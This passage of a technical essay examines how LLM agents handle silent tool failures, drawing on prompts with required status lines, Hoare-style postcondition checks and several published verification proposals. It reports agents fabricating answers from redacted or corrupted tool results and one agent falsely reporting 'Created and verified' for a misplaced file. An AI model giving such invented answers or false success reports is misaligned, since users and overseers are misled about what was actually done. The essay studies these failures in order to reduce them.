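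Sethi and colleagues suggest that the harness turn unsignalled failures into signalled ones by replacing redacted or corrupted values with explicit errors before the model sees them. They haven't tested this, but their results make it promising, because the model was almost never dishonest after an explicit error. The idea suits lookups better than actions. A harness can detect that `[REDACTED]` is not a bank balance, but it can't tell whether a `cp` worked or silently failed without checking the destination.

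### What the prompt can ask for

Asking the agent to be careful would be easier. Kraishan added a line to the system prompt telling the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. Fault detection rose by 0.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for its reasoning version, but neither change was statistically significant. Detection of altered values alone fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. False alarms didn't change.

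Sethi and colleagues got much better results with a prompt that required the agent to write a status line before its answer, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The prompt told the model to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, and listed examples such as an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text. They compared this with two prompts that asked the model to verify the result but gave it no failure state to report.

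| Prompt | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on the value the tool returned | 14.10% |
| The same, plus an instruction to verify | 6.54% |
| An instruction to verify, in place of the original one | 4.51% |
| The original, plus the required status line | 0.87% |

Across 688 questions, the status line turned 92 dishonest answers into honest ones and made one honest answer dishonest. It also reduced dishonest answers, though less completely, when the researchers added it to the prompts of three agent frameworks. The dishonest rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'. The CrewAI figures are for the half of the subject areas that the researchers hadn't used to choose the line.

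Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. This is plausible, since a model that must answer and has no approved way to report failure may well give a bad answer. But the examples in the status prompt also cover most of the benchmark's failure types, so some of the prompt's advantage may come from telling the model what to look for.

A bigger limitation is that the tool in this experiment never returned a usable value, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would have scored perfectly. The study therefore can't show how often the status line makes a model reject good results. A fair test would include working calls and count the false alarms, as Kraishan did.

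The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

- **The fault.** Some of Kraishan's altered values were probably impossible to spot, while Sethi's were visibly unusable. This is probably the most important difference, because even the plain instructions to verify cut Sethi's dishonest rate by more than half.
- **The moment.** Kraishan's agents had to notice a problem in the middle of a longer task. Kraishan suggests this as the reason why a short warning had worked in the earlier calculator study, where models judged a single result on request.
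- **The required output.** Kraishan's agents could follow the instruction without writing anything down, and the scoring would then have missed any problem they noticed. Sethi's model had to commit itself in writing.
- **The room for improvement.** Kraishan's averages include explicit errors, which agents already noticed about nine times in ten.

The models differed too, and Kraishan tested only one family. Someone could separate these explanations by adding a required status line to Kraishan's tasks.

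A harness could also search for the status line and hold back any answer that lacks it. The judge rated answers honest more than 99.6% of the time when the model wrote FAILED, but the model fabricated in 46% to 49% of cases when it left the line out.

The wording would have to change for shell commands because it counts an empty result as a failure, so an agent that followed it literally would report every successful `cp` as failed. A better version might offer three states, such as `effect: CONFIRMED`, `effect: FAILED` and `effect: NOT CHECKED`. An agent could still write CONFIRMED without checking, but the harness could search the trajectory for a check. This version is untested, and it would mainly improve the agent's report, while the user still wouldn't know whether the file had arrived.

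### Preconditions and postconditions

To find that out, somebody has to state what "worked" means for a given command and then test it. Computer scientists have a standard notation for this, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. A Hoare triple has the form

{P} C {Q}

where C is a command, P is its precondition and Q its postcondition. The triple means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For the configuration file, it might be:

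{`app.conf` exists, and the agent may write to `/etc/app/`}
`cp app.conf /etc/app/`
{`/etc/app/app.conf` has the same contents as `app.conf`}

If Q required only that `/etc/app/app.conf` exists, an old version of the file would satisfy it. The triple also doesn't guarantee Q if P is false, so an agent that lacks permission to write to the folder can't rely on Q.

Bertrand Meyer turned this notation into a way of dividing responsibility between parts of a program, which he called design by contract. The caller must make sure the precondition holds, and in return the routine it calls must make sure the postcondition holds when it finishes. Meyer's language, Eiffel, lets programmers write both conditions into the code and have the program test them as it runs.

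Hoare aimed to prove that whenever a program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition P, the postcondition Q holds when it finishes. An agent can rarely prove this on a real machine, where disks fill up and other programs change files. It can only test Q after each run, and a pass shows only that Q held for that run.

### Four checks

The table gives a check for each of four common actions and a situation in which that check would pass even though the action had failed.

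| Action | Postcondition | Check | Can pass wrongly if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the repository | The current folder is in the intended repository | `git rev-parse --show-toplevel`, compared with the expected path | the agent expects the wrong path |
| Run the tests | The intended tests ran and passed | Read how many tests `pytest` collected and how many passed | the tests don't cover the change |
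| Write a file | The file has the intended contents | `cmp app.conf /etc/app/app.conf && echo same` | the source file was already wrong |
| Start a server | The new version answers requests | `curl -f localhost:8000/version` | an old server still holds the port and reports the same version |

Checking the number of collected tests would have immediately exposed the empty runs in pyflow. That check isn't quite enough, because `pytest` also collects tests that it then skips. The agent should therefore confirm that at least one test passed, and preferably about as many as in an earlier run.

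The file check ends with `&& echo same` because `cmp` alone prints nothing when two files match. With this addition, no output means the agent has no confirmation of a match, either because the files differ or because the harness lost the output. Any check can be written to print something on success.

A server needs time to start, so a refused connection in the first second doesn't mean that it failed. The agent should try again for a while before drawing a conclusion. It should also ask for something that only the new version can return, because a health check can pass for the version that was running before the agent's fix, as Yang and colleagues' did.

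The first check would have saved most of the work in Zhao and colleagues' run with the silent change of directory. After the `cd` at step 3, the agent could have run `git rev-parse --show-toplevel`, which prints the top folder of the current repository. This command would have failed because the agent was still in `/app`, where there was no repository, and `git add` later failed for the same reason. The agent would have seen the error 20 steps earlier, before it had written any of the site.

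The agent would still have had to act on the error, which many agents in failed runs didn't do, and then search for the repository again. If it had put the check in the same call as the `cd`, it would have received the error at step 2 without an extra turn.

### Proposals that attach checks to tools

Several groups have proposed building such conditions into an agent's tools so that the agent doesn't have to remember them. The designs differ mainly in what they check, and some would not detect a silent failure.

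*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a Hoare-style contract. The system keeps a record of trusted facts. A tool may run only if those facts satisfy its precondition, and its result enters the record only if the result satisfies the postcondition. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark with tools from real services, GPT-5.2 completed 57.0% of tasks with both checks, 52.5% without the preconditions and 46.2% without the postconditions. The three setups ranked in the same order with DeepSeek V3.2. The postcondition checks rejected 11.8% of all calls, and about half of those (6.3% of all calls) had returned nothing.

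ToolGate comes closest to testing Sethi and colleagues' idea of catching bad results before they reach the model, and its results look encouraging. However, its postconditions check what the tool returned, not what it did. A `cp` returns nothing whether or not it works, so a rule about its output would have to accept both cases or reject both. Liu and colleagues also don't report how many of the rejected empty results were correct. The paper's conclusion describes ToolGate as a way to evaluate models, which doesn't match the system in the rest of the paper, so the paper's figures warrant some caution.

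*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks conditions before a command runs. The program identifies what the command needs, such as a path or a Python module, and looks for it on the machine. In the paper's tests, 94% of the program's warnings were correct, and its overall score implies that it caught about 72% of the invalid commands. On 79 tasks, it reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%.

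StateMirror might well have caught the outdated test path in pyflow, since the folder didn't exist. It would probably have missed the silent change of directory, because the agent's command computed its destination as it ran, and StateMirror skips any condition whose value it can't determine in advance. Most of the savings probably come from commands that would have returned an error anyway, because the researchers found their cases largely by searching for error messages.

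*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a wrapper that inspects the environment after an action. A read-only check returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper repeats the action only if the result is false. In one simulated task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. When faults were frequent, the wrapper raised the success rate from 64% to 100% and reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%.

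The gain is partly due to a weak comparison, because the ordinary agent's prompt told it to retry without checking. The wrapper also runs its check only after an ambiguous response, such as a timeout, and accepts any success the tool reports. If a harness treated exit status 0 as success, the wrapper would never check the result of a silent `cp` that exited with 0. Checking reported successes too would be a simple fix, but it would mean checking many more calls.

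*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing how a postcondition check affects an agent that has received a false success report. In some runs the tool reported success when the requested change hadn't happened, and in others it reported failure when the change had. Wang compared agents that could get evidence about the real state with agents that couldn't. Over 144 matched pairs of runs, the evidence reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95% interval 18.1 to 37.5).

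The reduction varied widely between models, from 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Wang, GPT already reported outcomes cautiously and so avoided these false claims even without the evidence. An agent that declines to claim success isn't necessarily more useful, though, because the user still has to find out what happened.

Wang's experiment also gave some agents no way to look at the real state, whereas a coding agent can usually check it by running `ls` or `cmp`. The 27.8 points therefore measure how much the evidence helps an agent that would otherwise lack it, not how often a coding agent would think to look for it.

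| Proposal | What it examines | Would it catch a `cp` that silently copied nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| *ToolGate* | The tool's output | No, unless it rejected every silent `cp` |
| *StateMirror* | Conditions before the command runs | Only if a missing file or folder was the cause |
| *Verified Tool Calls* | The environment, after an ambiguous response | No, if the harness reports success |
| Wang's verification | The environment, after the action | Yes, if someone has written a check for the file |

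*Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, but its definition of a conforming run requires only the preconditions and a set of separate rules to hold, so a run can conform even if a postcondition fails. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), by contrast, argues that a completed action doesn't confirm any change in the world, and calls for independent confirmation, such as a callback from the system or the user's approval. Asking the user each time would be impractical for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands, but it may be reasonable before a release.

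Wang points out that an interface can make the agent's next action safe without revealing whether the last one succeeded. For example, running `mkdir -p build` again creates the folder if it's missing and does no harm if it exists. This helps with lost responses and temporary faults, but not when the command keeps failing silently for the same reason.

### What checks cost

Checks can add very little overhead. StateMirror's took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens, while recovering from an invalid command took agents a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens in the runs where they recovered.

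Suppose a check needs its own turn, which takes one step, and leads to a repair 80% of the time. If an unnoticed failure wastes 20 steps, roughly as it did with the website, then by the earlier rule the check saves steps on average only if the chance of failure is above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 20), or about 6%. That is a high failure rate for an ordinary `cd`, but a `cd` whose destination came from a search that might have found nothing is much more likely to reach it. Adding the check to the original call lowers the threshold to almost zero.

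Agents can also check too much. In Fan and colleagues' study, making the agent keep a written plan cut costs by about 30% for the two strongest models on SWE-bench Verified, mainly by reducing the checks they ran after editing. Their success rates fell by only 2.0 and 0.4 points, and neither drop was statistically significant. Much of that checking, such as rerunning the same tests, was probably redundant. The study doesn't show that agents can safely skip the first check of an unverified change.

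*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off between harnesses. OpenCode accepted only solutions that passed its tests. It produced none of the plausible but wrong solutions that OpenHands sometimes accepted, but it ran out of time more often. For a user who can't easily review the code, a timeout is usually better than a wrong solution that looks right.

### Weak checks and old information

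A check can be too weak to detect a failure. In the *Verified Tool Calls* experiments, an invoice record could exist without its amount, so a check that looked only for the record would have passed. Programmers can test a check by deliberately breaking something and seeing whether the check detects it. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes a harness with a separate gate that decides whether work is complete, reports that this method exposed 47 gate defects that an ordinary test suite had missed.

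A simpler safeguard is to run the check before the action as well as after it. If `/etc/app/app.conf` already matches the source, the check will pass whether or not `cp` works. A check that fails before the action and passes afterwards is much better evidence that something changed.

A postcondition check can also read out-of-date information. Some online databases keep several copies of their data and take a moment to update them all, so a check straight after a successful change may still find the old value. If the agent then repeats the action, it may create a duplicate. This is why the *Verified Tool Calls* wrapper has an "unknown" result and waits before checking again. Files on a local disk rarely have this problem, but an agent can still be misled by a test report left over from an earlier run.

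A condition can also be true when an agent checks it and false soon afterwards. The agents in *Incident-Arena* tested a database repair just before a hidden process undid it. Repeating the important checks at the end of the task would catch some of these cases, though in this one the repeated check would also have had to run for more than a second.

### Who should write and run them

The hardest objection to postcondition checks is that the agent may write the check itself, using the same mistaken belief that caused the failure. Zhao and colleagues' Gemini agent built everything in its home directory, then confirmed that the access rules there were correct. A check based on the task description, which named `/srv/shared`, would have exposed the mistake.

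Meyer's division of responsibility suggests a sensible default for who should write each check. A tool's developer knows what it is supposed to do, so they should write checks such as reading a file back after an edit. The user or the project's maintainers know what the task requires, so they should specify the folder, the tests and the version that the server must report. Models can help draft these conditions. *Contract2Tool* (2026) uses a generator to propose what each tool requires and produces, then converts the proposals into a fixed vocabulary and validates them.

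The harness should run the checks, because a model can forget an instruction to run them. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks constraints on a model by what it takes to break them. A constraint that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake, while one that a program tests fails only if the test has a bug. The strongest kind makes the rule impossible to break. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes an example, a tool that releases a payment only once a stated goal has been met. A coding harness could likewise refuse to accept "task complete" until the required tests had run.

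*Bounded Loops* gives an example of a separate gate checking an agent's work. A command-line agent had to create a file in the current folder. On all four attempts, it created the file in its own scratch folder and reported "Created and verified", and the gate found no change in the project folder and rejected the work. The gate prevented a false success, but its check didn't show why the agent had failed. The experimenters nearly published the failure as a weakness of the agent before they found that they had configured the agent wrongly.

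Nobody can write checks in advance for every one-off script, so agents will have to write some themselves. *WEFT* (2026), a system for training agents, reduces the risk of faulty checks by having a separate agent write them and test them on an example run that a model has already accepted. The second agent can still misunderstand the task, but it hasn't built up the working agent's assumptions, such as being in the right folder. When a separate agent would be too expensive, the working agent can at least write the check before it acts, base it on the user's request, and include the check's output in its report so the user can see what it tested.
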